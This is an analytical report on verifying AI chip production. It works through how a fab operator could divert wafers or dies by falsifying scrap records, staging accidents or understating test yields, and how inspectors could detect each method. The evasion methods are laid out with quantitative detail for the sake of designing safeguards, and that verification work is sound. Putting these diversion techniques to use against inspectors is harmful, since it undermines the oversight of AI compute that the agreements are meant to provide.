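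The operator can avoid having to hide even the last fifty steps by waiting until the wafers are finished. Before wafer test, fabs usually measure small test structures between the dies and reject wafers whose readings fall outside agreed limits. The operator can falsify those readings and write off finished wafers. Inflating scrap this way works on whole lots as well as small groups. Using full lots, the operator would have to write off 143 a year. The hidden wafers would still need testing and packaging elsewhere.

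### What causes scrap and how much of it is normal

Wafers break when a robot mishandles them or heat stresses them. Contaminated chemicals or dirty chambers ruin other wafers, and some go through the wrong recipe. Machines also stop mid-process, and Critical Manufacturing's *Handle Abort Mid Process* describes how staff then classify each wafer, for example as processed or not processed, so that the software can assign the right follow-up. Wang and colleagues complained that even with careful staff, the number or position of wafers in a carrier often didn't match the MES record, and that one resulting mistake could corrode a machine and send thousands of wafers to scrap.

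A fab scraps a wafer when someone notices the fault, which may be weeks after the step that caused it. An irregular history is also not suspicious in itself. *Modelling and Control of Production Systems based on Observed Inter-event Times* (2022), a doctoral thesis with data from a wafer fab in Reutlingen, reports that lots failing an inspection may drop out of production, and that rework makes the number of steps differ from lot to lot.

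Chipmakers do not publish their routine scrap rates, so the rates used here are assumptions. A mature process probably finishes 95 to 99 per cent of its wafers, and a new one fewer. If the reference fab scraps 1.4 per cent of its 600,000 yearly wafers (8,400) but declares 2.0 per cent (12,000), the difference is 3,600 wafers, which covers the 3,570 needed for 100,000 hidden dies.

Neither figure looks odd. An inspector with several years of honest data might still notice the change, even though scrap is irregular. If the real losses came in clusters of 25 wafers, the yearly total would vary by roughly 460 wafers either way, and an extra 3,570 would be far outside that range. But if the operator cheats from the first inspection, the inspector has no honest year to compare with. The operator also doesn't need to report a higher scrap rate. Processes improve with practice, so a fab whose scrap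 rate has fallen from 2.0 to 1.4 per cent can keep reporting 2.0.

The scheme is much easier to detect if inspectors ask for scrap figures by product. If a tenth of the reference fab's wafers carry AI chips, it starts 60,000 AI wafers a year and scraps 840 of them. Falsely reporting another 3,570 as scrap brings the total to 4,410, which raises the declared scrap rate for AI wafers from 1.4 to over 7 per cent while other products stay at 1.4. If the operator keeps the declared rate for AI wafers to 2.0 per cent, it can hide only 360 a year, or about 10,000 dies. Raising the declared rate by 0.6 percentage points can therefore hide 3,570 wafers only if the fab makes little besides AI chips or inspectors see only the fab's total. A fab that makes mostly AI chips would be a natural choice for a state planning to cheat.

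### Large scrap events and who hears about them

An operator hiding diverted wafers might prefer to report one large accident rather than many small losses. Accidents large enough to provide cover do happen. On 19 January 2019, TSMC discovered that a supplier's batch of photoresist, the light-sensitive coating used in printing, had contaminated wafers at its Fab 14B in Taiwan. TSMC (2019) explained that an abnormally treated component of the photoresist had created a foreign polymer, and that engineers noticed the problem only when wafer yields deviated from normal. The company expected the incident to cut its first-quarter revenue by about US$550 million.

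It is unclear how many wafers TSMC scrapped. bit-tech's *TSMC warns of £426m hit from Fab 14B yield issue* gives the company's first estimate as 10,000 affected wafers, some of them partly salvageable. AnandTech's *TSMC’s Fab 14B Photoresist Material Incident* mentions media reports of between 10,000 and 30,000 but says TSMC never confirmed either number. Dividing the US$550 million shortfall by 30,000 wafers gives about US$18,000 each, which is more than a wafer of that generation is likely to have sold for. Either TSMC lost more wafers than the press reported, or part of the shortfall came from related disruption.

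For the reference fab, 10,000 wafers would cover nearly three years of diversion. An even larger number would be believable. After an earthquake in Taiwan, unnamed insiders cited in TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #Wafer* expected 10,000 to 20,000 wafers to be scrapped across three TSMC sites. There does seem to be a limit, though. A rumour claimed that the memory maker SK Hynix had produced 240,000 defective wafers. Tom's Hardware's *SK Hynix Admits to Some DRAM Production Flaws, Calls the Cops* pointed out that this exceeded a single fab's monthly capacity and judged a failure on that scale close to impossible, given the checks that fabs carry out.

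However, many people outside the fab learn of a large accident. In the photoresist case, TSMC worked out replacement deliveries with each affected customer. TechSpot's *TSMC receives bad chemicals, stopping production for Nvidia and Huawei chips* named Nvidia, Huawei and MediaTek as the fab's main customers, and Shin-Etsu, JSR and Dow as the three possible suppliers. Investors also learned of the loss, because TSMC booked NT$3.4 billion (about US$110 million) for it in its 2019 accounts. An inspector told of such an accident could ask the chemical supplier whether it had received a complaint, and the customers whether their chips had arrived late.

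An invented accident would therefore be risky for a commercial fab with foreign customers. A fab whose chemical suppliers, customers and accountants all answer to one state could stage it more safely. Exaggerating a real accident might be safer still, because every witness would confirm that it happened and only the number of scrapped wafers would be false. TSMC scrapped more wafers than it had first estimated, to protect the quality of what it delivered, so some of the rejected wafers may have held working dies. A cheating state would keep those dies.

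An operator could also use a computer failure, such as a virus outbreak, to explain both a burst of scrap and a gap in the tool logs that would have contradicted the scrap claim. A virus outbreak hit TSMC's systems and machines in August 2018, and the company recorded a loss of nearly NT$2.6 billion.

### The chips that Citiraya was supposed to crush

The best-documented case of scrap chips returning to market involves Citiraya Industries in Singapore, which recovered precious metals from electronic scrap, including used computer chips, for several semiconductor companies. According to The Star's *Fugitive Singapore tycoon charged with CBT over US$51mil embezzlement case* (2024), prosecutors allege that its chief executive, Ng Teck Lee, sent material overseas for sale instead of crushing it, and a 2008 press report put the alleged proceeds at more than US$51 million. One charge covers 6,791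 kg from five companies in 2005, of which 2,918 kg belonged to the German chipmaker Infineon, according to Singapore Law Watch's *Former CEO of Citiraya Industries slapped with a misappropriation charge*.

Ng stayed out of Singapore for almost two decades before his arrest. In May 2026 he faced 38 further charges, described in *Additional Charges for Former CEO of Citiraya Industries* (2026) by CPIB, Singapore's anti-corruption bureau. CPIB alleges that in 2003 and 2004 he paid three people a total of S$35,000 to avoid completely crushing AMD chips that were due to go to Citiraya, to skip sampling and weighing another company's gold scrap, and to show Citiraya favour.

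These allegations are unproven, and they concern scrap chips from ordinary commerce, not AI wafers. If they are true, large and security-conscious companies lost tonnes of chips at the one point where they relied on someone else's word that the chips had been destroyed. The alleged bribes were tiny compared with the alleged profit. The companies had every reason to want the chips crushed, whereas a cheating fab would want them intact.

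A smaller version of the trade is common. SIA, the US chip industry association, describes people removing components from scrapped circuit boards sent for recycling and re-marking them as new. Documented thefts of rejected wafers from a fab are much harder to find. One of the closest public cases is Andrew Huang's. He suspected that his odd memory cards came from material meant for scrap, but he never proved it.

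### What the records can reveal

Inspectors can begin with the lot histories. They would take a sample of finished lots, list the 25 wafers that each one started with, and trace every wafer through all splits and merges to establish whether it was shipped, scrapped or is still in process. They need to trace individual wafers because the count can be correct even if wafers have been swapped. They can also check for missing child lots. Hsieh's scheme numbers these in sequence, so if a lot has children .2, .3 and .5, the fab should be able to show what happened to .4.

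This exposes careless deletions and child lots that went on hold and never came back. It does not catch a well-kept false scrap entry, because the operator wants the wafer's history to end there. The next test is to search the machines' logs for wafers that were processed after their scrap date. A single etching record dated two days after a wafer was supposedly destroyed would be very hard to explain. An operator that has moved the wafers into a false experiment avoids this, but an experiment that begins at step 950 needs wafers with some forty finished layers. If the MES lists plain test wafers as the source, the records contradict each other.

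Scrap figures by step and machine give a third test. The reference fab declares 1,000 rejects a month over a thousand steps, or about one per step, so 300 false ones wouldn't stand out if the operator spread them evenly. But it would then have to hide a lot of processing on those it recorded as scrapped at early steps. If it recorded them at late steps instead, those steps would show unusually high scrap. Real scrap also tends to have a common cause, such as one chamber or one batch of chemical, so 1,190 small groups of rejects in a year with no machine in common would be strange. The operator could blame one machine, but it would have to explain why it never repaired it.

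Inspectors can judge such patterns using two practices from diversion path analysis. Murphey and Schleter assessed a series of small removals by its total, so inspectors should add up a year's scrap rather than ask whether each loss of three wafers is believable. Murphey and Schleter also listed innocent causes in advance, and a fab could do the same by depositing a list of scrap causes and their usual frequency at the start. The operator could pad the list, but it would have to choose its excuses beforehand and keep to them.

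### Counting the wafers before they are destroyed

All these checks use the operator's data. The only direct way to test a scrap figure is to inspect the scrap. *Semiconductor Hardware Security Assurance* (Nenni, 2025) lists reconciling scrap against die counts as one way a chip company can check the integrity of its manufacturing, so the idea is familiar to the industry. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would treat a broken AI chip as a working one until its destruction is certified. If that rule also covered wafers, a wafer the operator couldn't present for inspection would count as output.

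Checking the scrap would be manageable, since at 1,000 rejects a month the reference fab would fill forty carriers, weighing about 130 kg without the pods. The operator would put each rejected wafer in a sealed store. Inspectors would come at intervals, read the marks, compare them with the scrap list and watch the wafers being crushed to fragments. They should use their own reader, because the operator could tamper with the fab's sorting machine. For the same reason, Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, criticised Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant, where international inspectors had to share a laboratory with the operator.

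A cheating operator could respond by keeping the good wafers it reported as scrap and filling the scrap store with others. Counting the wafers would not reveal this, and neither would checking their marks if the operator forged them, so inspectors also have to examine the pattern. A convincing dummy needs the right design, finished to the stage at which the records say the wafer failed. Putting another AI wafer through the same steps would gain the operator nothing, because it would have to start that wafer off the books. The operator could save effort by printing only the top layers on a test wafer, which might look right from above. Cutting the wafer and examining the edge under an electron microscope would show that the lower layers are missing.

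Inspectors would need to cut only a few scrapped wafers to find a dummy. If 300 of a month's 1,000 scrapped wafers were dummies, cutting ten at random would have a 97 per cent chance of finding at least one. For the smaller scheme, with about 30 dummies a month, cutting ten a month would give the same chance over a year.

Shattered wafers are harder to verify. An operator could report that three wafers burst inside a furnace and hand over a bag of shards from old test wafers. Inspectors could weigh the bag, since a whole wafer weighs about 130 grams, and require the fragments that carry the identifying marks and some of the pattern. Because pieces do go missing in real breakages, the agreement could allow a small number of incomplete wafers a year and count any above that as production. Inspectors also have to count scrapped wafers before they are reclaimed, because reclaiming removes the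 evidence of what they were.

### Why wafers are easier to account for than plutonium

Nuclear inspectors have never been able to count their way out of this problem. Lyman describes why. In a plant that handles plutonium as liquid or powder, operators have to measure it, and at reprocessing plants the combined error was about 1 per cent of the material passing through. The smallest loss that accounting can be expected to reveal follows from:

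*E = 3.29 × σ × A*

Here σ is the relative measurement error and *A* is the amount processed between two inventories. The factor 3.29 gives a 95 per cent chance of detection with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. For Rokkasho, with one inventory a year, the smallest detectable loss was 246 kg of plutonium, against a detection goal of 8 kg. Someone who took 8 kg a year would remove about 0.1 per cent of the throughput, well below the measurement error, and could continue for years.

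Scrap was the worst problem. At Tokai, another Japanese site, decades of work had left 100 to 150 kg of plutonium in scrap, according to press reports. Much of it was so impure that instruments could measure it only to within 10 to 50 per cent. A neighbouring fuel plant had 69 kg unaccounted for by 1994, largely because powder clung to the equipment. The operator spent about US$100 million cleaning out and replacing the equipment, and brought the figure below 10 kg in 1996.

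Wafers are easier to account for than plutonium because they are separate, numbered objects. If inspectors could measure the reference fab's wafers no better than plutonium, the same formula would put the smallest detectable loss at almost 20,000 wafers a year, enough for some 550,000 dies. But if three wafers go missing from each lot, every missing wafer can be identified, and the losses add up from lot to lot without cancelling out. Unlike plutonium, wafers don't stick to the inside of pipes, and inspectors can settle a doubtful count by counting again. The mismatches that Wang and colleagues described were mistakes that a recount can settle, which is why a machine that reads the marks could find them.

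Stealing slowly can defeat plutonium accounting, but it gains a thief little with wafers if someone independent counts them at both ends of production. That protection is lost wherever the fab's accounts depend on a rate instead of a count, such as a scrap percentage that nobody checks against real wafers, or the share of dies on a good wafer that the tester rejects.

Lyman's cases also show that a discrepancy can be hard to resolve once it is found. Disputes over missing plutonium went on for years while operators resisted opening their equipment. At the British plant Thorp, a leak of about 190 kg of plutonium went unnoticed for eight months and was first detected through the accounts, not the safety instruments. A rule that automatically adds missing wafers to declared production would spare a fab inspectorate long disputes over what happened to them.

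### Which measures each pathway trips

One column covers a child lot that the operator falsely records as scrapped before its last steps, and the other covers finished wafers that the operator writes off at the end.

| Measure | Child lot scrapped late, then processed under another identity | Finished wafers written off as scrap |
|---|---|---|
| Wafer-start accounting | Defeated: every blank is genuine and declared | Defeated for the same reason |
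| Mask control | Mostly defeated: only the last few layers show extra exposures, and the false experiment explains them | Defeated: every exposure belongs to a declared wafer |
| Tool and MES log audit | Tripped if a log shows the wafer after its scrap date, or if an experiment appears with layers already on it | Defeated, unless the final measurements contradict the scrap entry |
| Utility metering | Defeated: nearly all the processing was declared | Defeated: all of it was |
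| Sampling of wafers | Seldom tripped: about two carriers are in the building at a time, though reading a wafer's mark would expose them | Tripped only if inspectors find where the wafers wait |
| Witnessed scrap destruction | Tripped if inspectors check marks and patterns, not just the number | Tripped on the same condition |
| Die ID registry | Tripped only if a hidden chip turns up later and its identifier leads to a scrapped wafer or to nothing | Same |
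| Exit monitoring | Tripped if the wafers leave unlisted, defeated if they leave as scrap | Same |

The case in the last row is a good reason to put the crusher inside the fab. Scrap normally goes out to recyclers and reclaimers, so an inspector who checks a lorry against a list of declared scrap will find that they match, even if good wafers were declared as scrap. If rejected AI wafers may leave only as fragments, any whole wafer in a scrap shipment is a violation, and the guard at the gate doesn't need to identify it.

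## Falsified yield

An operator that writes off good wafers still has to explain where those wafers went. It can avoid this by declaring every wafer but underreporting how many of its dies work. The hidden chips then come from wafers that inspectors have already counted.

### How wafer test sorts dies

At wafer test, the tester powers each die through its probes, sends it patterns of signals and compares the responses with the correct ones. When one company designs a chip and another, called a foundry, makes it, the foundry usually runs this test. The dies that pass go to an assembly plant, which packages and retests them (Rahman, Forte and colleagues, *CSST*, 2014).

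A die can fail in two ways. SemiAnalysis' *Samsung Electronics Cultural Issues Are Causing Disasters In Samsung Foundry* calls it a catastrophic loss when a transistor or a piece of wiring doesn't work at all. In a parametric loss, everything works, but the chip misses its target for speed, power or voltage.

Test engineers sort dies into three groups. A good die works everywhere and meets its targets. A partly good die has a few faulty blocks that the factory can switch off, or runs too slowly for the best product, and the company may sell it as a lesser one. The rest are rejects. The tester records the result for each position on a wafer map. The rejects stay on the wafer until the assembly plant cuts it up and picks out the dies that passed.

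The company chooses the limits that separate these groups. SemiAnalysis's sources said that the Exynos 2200, a Samsung phone chip, at first had terrible parametric yields. Another source said the final chip's parametric yield was around 80 per cent, after Samsung accepted higher power use and lower performance. If both accounts are right, much of that gain came from looser limits. A cheating operator can do the opposite and set limits so strict that working dies fail them.

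### Four ways to reject a working die

The operator can falsify the result at different points, and each leaves different evidence. The table is based on how testing works, not on known cases.

| Method | What the operator does | What an inspector could find |
|---|---|---|
| Edited result | It lets the die pass and changes the wafer map afterwards | The tester's own log disagrees with the map |
| Rigged test program | It adds a hidden rule that fails chosen dies | The log and map agree, but the die passes on another program |
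| Tightened limit | It demands more speed or less power than the chip needs | A repeat of the same test confirms the failure, though the die works |
| Refused salvage | It rejects every die that has even one faulty block | Every record is accurate, and the die works with that block switched off |

The first two methods require the operator to lie about a measurement, but the last two require only a strict definition of a working die, which the operator could defend as concern for quality. An agreement should therefore count a die as working if it can compute at all, at any speed and with any number of blocks switched off.

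In every case, a few test engineers can falsify the yield. Workers on the fab floor process the wafers normally and see nothing unusual.

### Three dies from each wafer

At the reference fab, an AI wafer has 63 dies, of which 28 are perfect. Suppose the operator reports 25. The declared yield is then 39.7 per cent instead of 44.4. Turning the Poisson formula around gives the defect density that each yield implies:

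*D = −ln(die yield) / A*

For a die of 8.14 cm², the true defect density is 0.100 defects per square centimetre and the declared one is 0.114, so the operator is overstating its defect density by about 14 per cent.

An operator who keeps three dies from each wafer would have 100,000 after about 33,300 wafers, or 5.6 per cent of yearly starts. Ghost lots would need only about 3,570 wafers to yield the same number, because the operator keeps every good die on a ghost wafer. But ghost wafers are extra production, whereas the 33,300 wafers are already in the accounts.

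Falsifying yield works only on wafers that carry declared AI chips, since a wafer of phone chips has no AI dies to hide. The table again uses an assumed 60,000 AI wafer starts a year at the reference fab.

| Dies hidden per wafer | Declared good dies | Claimed defects per cm² | Wafers needed for 100,000 dies | Share of the fab's AI wafers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 | 0.104 | 100,000 | More than it has |
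| 2 | 26 | 0.109 | 50,000 | 83 per cent |
| 3 | 25 | 0.114 | 33,300 | 56 per cent |
| 5 | 23 | 0.124 | 20,000 | 33 per cent |
| 8 | 20 | 0.141 | 12,500 | 21 per cent |

The operator would do best to spread the theft evenly over all 60,000 wafers, taking five dies from every three. The claimed defect density would then be 0.107 everywhere, and no group of wafers would look worse than another. To hide 10,000 dies a year, the operator would take one die from every sixth wafer, and the declared yield would fall from 44.4 to 44.2 per cent.

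An operator can hide many more dies by leaving salvaged ones out of its declaration. Under the earlier assumption that the factory can switch off faulty blocks in half of the die's area, 42 dies per wafer are usable, of which 28 are perfect. If the operator declares only the perfect ones, it keeps 14 per wafer and needs about 7,100 wafers to hide 100,000 dies. If it did this on every AI wafer, it would have 840,000 hidden chips a year, half the number of perfect dies it declares. All of the hidden chips would have some blocks switched off.

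### Why a false yield is hard to recognise

Averaging over many wafers removes most of the random variation in yield. If defects fall at random, the number of good dies on one wafer varies by about four either way, so a shortfall of three on a single wafer could easily be chance. The average over a hundred wafers varies by only about 0.4, so a steady shortfall of three would be obvious to anyone who knew the true average. But inspectors don't know the true average and have no good way to work it out from outside.

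The yield of a new process is still changing, so an operator could overstate its defect density by reporting each improvement a little late. Tom's Hardware reports in *Spitballing Nvidia's RTX 5090 GPU die manufacturing costs* that TSMC's N5 generation reached 0.05 to 0.06 defects per square centimetre eighteen months after mass production began. If a process improved steadily from 0.15 to 0.05 over that period, an operator who claimed 0.114 when the true figure was 0.100 would be reporting less than three months behind.

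Truthfully reported yields can also differ widely between factories. Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* cites two unnamed people who put the yield of HBM3E, the stacked memory used in AI chips, at 20 to 30 per cent at the Chinese memory maker CXMT and around 70 per cent at SK Hynix, the market leader. These figures concern memory, but an inspector told that a new logic line yielded 25 per cent would likewise have little reason to call the figure false.

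Each new design changes the expected yield too. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said a design flaw had made the Blackwell processor's yield low, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang admits AI chip design flaw was '100% Nvidia's fault'*. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that the Chinese company Huawei went from two dies of about 665 mm² in its Ascend 910C to two of about 400 mm² in the Ascend 950, probably to improve yield. An inspector with years of honest yield figures for the 910C would have to collect new ones for the 950.

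### Published yields for AI chips

Most published yield figures for AI chips are estimates by outsiders. Epoch AI estimated the production cost of Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell processor, using a yield of 40 to 70 per cent for each die, with 60 as the most likely value, because no exact figure was public. XPU.pub used 45 per cent for Blackwell in an illustrative calculation. Tom's Hardware assumed 0.05 defects per square centimetre for a large Nvidia graphics chip made on the same process. With that figure, an online calculator gave 47 perfect dies per wafer and 21 with at least one defect, many of which Nvidia could still sell.

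Yield estimates for Huawei's chips, which the Chinese foundry SMIC makes, are lower and less certain. TechNode's *Huawei to ship 700,000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 despite yield challenges* (2025) relays an estimate by the brokerage Mizuho of around 30 per cent for the 910C. An earlier press report gave 20 per cent for its predecessor, the 910B. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly facing bad AI chip yields* questions that figure because production at such a yield would make no financial sense and the reporter may have misunderstood what "defective" meant.

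The last column below applies the Poisson formula to these yields, using Epoch AI's die size for the Huawei chips.

| Chip | Source | Die yield | Implied defects per cm² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B200 | Epoch AI | 40 to 70 per cent, most likely 60 | 0.045 to 0.115 |
| Nvidia Blackwell | XPU.pub | 45 per cent, as an illustration | 0.09 |
| Nvidia RTX 5090 | Tom's Hardware | 69 per cent perfect | 0.05, assumed |
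| Huawei Ascend 910C | TechNode, citing Mizuho | About 30 per cent | 0.18 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | Press report that Tom's Hardware doubts | 20 per cent | 0.24 |

The entries may not all measure the same thing. One may count only perfect dies and another all saleable ones, and it isn't clear whether Mizuho's 30 per cent applies to a single die or to the finished chip, which contains two. Epoch AI gives 50 to 85 per cent as typical for advanced processes, with large dies at the lower end.

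These ranges are far too wide to expose the cheating in the example. At the reference fab, Epoch AI's range for the B200 would put yearly output between 1.5 and 2.6 million good AI dies. That 1.1 million spread is eleven times the number of dies the operator wants to hide, and the range includes both the true yield of 44 per cent and the false yield of 40 per cent.

Output estimates differ widely as well. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025) estimated that Huawei would ship 805,000 Ascend chips in 2025, and considered a reported figure of 200,000 badly wrong. Yield explains only part of that gap, because the higher estimate also counted a stock of more than 2.9 million dies that Huawei had obtained from TSMC. But the report concluded that small increases in yield would let SMIC make several million Ascend dies from fewer wafers. An operator can hide dies just as efficiently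 by understating yield by a few points.

Economics is also a poor guide to whether a reported yield is true, because a state that badly wants chips may accept a very low one. Tom's Hardware doubted the 20 per cent figure on economic grounds, but Reuters' sources describe CXMT preparing to start production at about that yield because Chinese AI companies can't get enough memory elsewhere.

### Testing the rejects again

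Inspectors who can't judge a yield from outside have to examine the dies. The checks below are inferences from how fabs work, not part of a published inspection scheme.

The most direct check is to retest rejected dies that the inspectors have chosen. It could run as follows:

1. The operator tests a batch of wafers and gives the inspectors the wafer maps, or a cryptographic fingerprint of them, so that it can't change the results later.
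2. The inspectors seal the wafers before anyone cuts them up.
3. They pick rejected positions at random and have those dies tested on a machine whose program they have checked.
4. They also run dies that they know to be good and dies that they know to be dead, so that a rigged machine gives itself away.
5. They record whether each die computes at all, using much looser limits than the operator's.

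The reference fab has about 2.1 million genuine rejects a year on its AI wafers. If it also declared 100,000 good dies as rejects, they would make up 4.5 per cent of all declared rejects, and a random sample of 65 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. If it hid only 10,000 dies, the same chance would require sampling about 630 rejects a year, or 53 a month. That is much less work than opening the 360 carriers a month needed to find a ghost-lot scheme of that size.

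A dirty probe or a poor contact will make some good dies fail testing, so one working die among the rejects is weak evidence of falsification. If such errors accounted for 1 per cent of rejects, inspectors would need to test about 150 dies a year to detect the larger scheme and about 6,000 to detect the smaller one, each with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. The operator could reduce that risk by retesting rejects before declaring them, and inspectors could require it to do so.

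Retesting also requires the chip's test patterns, which reveal a good deal about its design, so the designer may refuse to share them. Retesting is useless once the operator has removed the hidden dies, because inspectors would then be sampling only genuine rejects.

### Defect maps and neighbouring products

Inspectors can also compare the wafer map with scans made between production steps, which record the positions of particles and pattern faults on some wafers. Dies with a serious recorded fault should fail more often than clean ones. If a fab reports many failed dies where the scans found nothing, inspectors can ask why. Real failures also tend to cluster near the wafer's edge or along a scratch, so an operator who carelessly picks good dies to report as failed will leave a pattern with no physical cause.

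If dies keep failing at the same position on the wafer, the operator can't blame a mask flaw. An 814 mm² die fills a scanner's whole exposure field, so a serious mask flaw would ruin all 63 dies on the wafer.

But these comparisons are weak evidence at best. Many recorded faults are harmless and many fatal ones go undetected, so recorded faults match test failures only loosely, even in an honest fab. The operator also holds both sets of data. If it had to deposit the scans before wafer test, it would have to choose which dies to invent faults on without knowing which ones worked. To hide three working dies, it would need to invent faults on about seven, since fewer than half of them would work. Software could do that fairly easily.

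Inspectors could also estimate defect density from the yield of another chip made on the same process. Tom's Hardware notes that SMIC makes the 910B and a much smaller Huawei phone processor on one process, and that the phone chip should have a considerably higher yield at the same defect density. For a phone chip of 100 mm², the Poisson formula gives a yield of 90.5 per cent at 0.100 defects per square centimetre and 89.3 per cent at 0.114. An operator claiming the higher density for its AI wafers would therefore also have to understate the phone chips' yield by about 1.2 percentage points, or eight of the roughly 640 dies on a wafer.

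This works best when a foreign customer buys the phone chips and counts the good ones itself. Even then, the method can't detect a difference as small as 0.014, because designs vary in how densely they pack their wiring and how many spare blocks they have. A design with a flaw like Blackwell's will yield badly even on a clean process. But a claimed defect density of 0.2 next to a neighbour's 0.1 would justify an investigation.

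### Counting the dies for destruction

The most reliable approach would be for inspectors to stop relying on yield and count each of the 63 positions on an AI wafer as a working chip until they see that die destroyed. The draft agreement discussed earlier applies this rule to broken AI chips. The operator would gain nothing from calling a good die dead, because it would still have to hand the die over.

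When an assembly plant cuts a wafer into dies, an adhesive film usually holds them in place while a machine lifts out the good ones. The rejects stay on the film. If the operator declared 25 good dies but the film has 28 gaps, someone has taken three dies that were declared as rejects. Inspectors could photograph each film and use software to count the gaps before the rejects are crushed.

At the reference fab, that means about 35 rejects on each of 60,000 wafers a year, or 5,750 dies a day. At full wafer thickness, a year's rejects would weigh about three tonnes. The operator could replace missing rejects with dummies, such as pieces of a test wafer cut to size, so inspectors would have to examine a sample. A reject brought in from another wafer would carry the wrong ECID. Some dead dies may not power up enough for inspectors to read their ECIDs, and those would require a microscope.

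Inspectors who count every reject also learn the fab's exact yield. The operator could reasonably object to that, so an agreement might let inspectors report only whether every position is accounted for.

### When a foundry cheats its customer

Chip designers have worried about the same trick for years, for commercial reasons. A foundry tells its customer that fewer chips worked than actually did, delivers that number and sells the rest. The lecture slides *Hardware Metering* (2018) define yield as the share of chips that the foundry doesn't discard, and note that the foundry decides or predicts it. If the customer pays per wafer, it has already paid for every die that the foundry keeps. SemiAnalysis heard that Qualcomm and Nvidia had negotiated with Samsung to pay per working die. Under that arrangement, a foundry earns nothing from a die it reports as dead unless it can sell that die elsewhere.

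Logic locking lets the designer count working chips by the secret keys it issues, but Rahman and colleagues found a weakness. The foundry has to unlock a chip before testing it, so nothing stops foundries from "pretending their yield is low during the test process and then requesting more keys". A foundry could request 63 keys, report 25 working chips and keep three more that work and are already unlocked.

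Contreras, Rahman and Tehranipoor (2013), in *Secure Split-Test for preventing IC piracy by untrusted foundry and assembly*, proposed to take the pass decision away from the foundry. In Secure Split-Test, the foundry runs the test but can't interpret the answers, because each chip scrambles its own. Only the design owner can tell which chips passed, and it then supplies the keys. The foundry had to exchange messages with the owner and wait for a key for every single die, which would slow testing badly. Rahman and colleagues redesigned the scheme so that the foundry could send the results for all the dies together:

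1. Each die generates a random number, stores it permanently and uses it to lock its functions and scramble its test results.
2. The die encrypts that number with the owner's public key, so the foundry can pass it on but not read it.
3. The foundry tests all the dies and sends the owner their ECIDs, encrypted numbers and scrambled results.
4. The owner decrypts each number, works out what a faultless die would have answered, and marks the dies whose answers match.
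5. The assembly plant packages those dies and tests them again with a fresh random number from the owner, so that it can't replay the old answers.
6. The owner sends a different key for each chip that passes, and can limit how many keys it issues.

The scheme works because the foundry no longer gains from reporting a false failure. If it corrupts the test result of a good die, the owner marks the die as failed and never sends the key, so the foundry is left with a chip that doesn't function. *An On-Chip Dynamically Obfuscated Wrapper for Protecting Supply Chain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2018) proposes a successor with similar aims. Plaza and Markov (2014) proposed a different solution, a lock that lets an untrusted factory test chips before anyone activates them.

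A determined state could still attack the locks. *Defense-in-Depth* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2019) argues that a foundry with advanced failure-analysis equipment should be able to extract a key from a chip by probing it. In the split-test scheme each chip has its own key, so the foundry would have to repeat this for each of 100,000 dies. Altering the masks to remove the lock would be more practical, but it would require a second mask set.

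### If the designer is also the cheater

Secure Split-Test relies on the designer wanting an honest count. A foreign company that designed the chip wants one, because it loses money on every die the foundry steals. Inspectors could then compare the company's list of passing dies, which the operator does not control, with the operator's figures.

The protection disappears when the designer and the foundry answer to the same state. The designer can mark the hidden dies as passed, send their keys, and show inspectors a shorter list. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues write that Huawei wants to own design, fabrication, memory and packaging, and they believe it already owns fabs. If a company like that cheated, the designer and the foundry would be two of its own departments, so splitting the work between them would give no protection.

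Locking chips could still be a useful check if an inspectorate held the keys. Each chip would need a key from the inspectorate to function, so the number of keys issued would equal the number of working chips, and the fab could not hide any by reporting a false yield. But the inspectorate would have to confirm that every chip contained the lock and that the designer had kept no other way to open it. Few governments would let a foreign body decide which of their processors work. Counting destroyed rejects looks more realistic for the rival powers that need verification most.

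### The reports about Samsung in 2022

In February 2022 the Korean outlet Infostockdaily reported that Samsung was examining whether executives at its foundry had falsified yields. According to TechPowerUp's *Samsung Employees Being Investigated for "Fabricating" Yields* (2022), the allegation covered the 3, 4 and 5 nanometre processes, and the inquiry included an audit of the money meant for improving yields. Wccftech's *Samsung Investigating Fraudulent 4nm Advanced Chip Technology Yields* reports that a Samsung official said the foundry had struggled to deliver the quantities customers ordered, which raised doubts about the yields it claimed. Wccftech added that no other publication had yet corroborated the report, and that Samsung officials called the investigation routine.

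SemiAnalysis later found the allegations credible because so many Korean outlets carried them, but warned that some details were unverified. The allegations included claims that the foundry had misled both its customers and Samsung's chairman. On an earnings call at the end of April, a Samsung vice-president said that the 5-nanometre process had reached a mature yield and that the 4-nanometre one had improved after a delay, as Park and Kim report in *Samsung Electronics "Foundry Yield Stabilization... Confident in Memory Superiority*. In June, Samsung replaced ten senior executives in its chip division, including the head of the foundry. KED Global's *Samsung Elec. executes surprise chip executive reshuffle* (2022) cites sources who linked the changes to a disappointing yield on a new phone processor, but this does not prove that the foundry falsified its figures.

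The press did report an inquiry, and in the accounts cited here Samsung played it down but did not deny it. It has not been proven that anyone falsified a yield. If someone did, the case shows that senior managers can be misled for a while about their own factory's yield, and an outside inspector would presumably be easier to mislead.

The alleged lie also ran in the opposite direction. Samsung's foundry supposedly overstated its yield, and missing deliveries exposed it. Understating yield is safer because the operator still delivers everything it declares, so no customer is left short.

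### Which measures a false yield trips

Measures that track materials or machines will not detect falsified yield. Wafer-start accounting, mask control and utility metering will find no discrepancy, because the operator has declared every wafer and all the work done on it. An audit of the MES and the processing machines' logs fails for the same reason. Extending the audit to the testers can reveal the falsification only if the operator edited the results after the test. If the operator instead tightened a test limit or rigged the test program, the testers' logs will agree with the wafer map.

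Sampling wafers does not reveal falsified yield if inspectors check only each wafer's identity, design and stage of processing, because all three are correct. Sampling becomes one of the best checks if inspectors also retest rejected dies before the wafers are cut up.

Witnessed destruction catches the theft if it covers individual dies and accounts for every position on the wafer. A rule that covers only whole scrapped wafers misses it. A die ID registry helps later if it lists dead dies as well as working ones. A running chip whose ECID belongs to a "dead" die is strong evidence of fraud, but the registry shows no discrepancy until someone finds such a chip.

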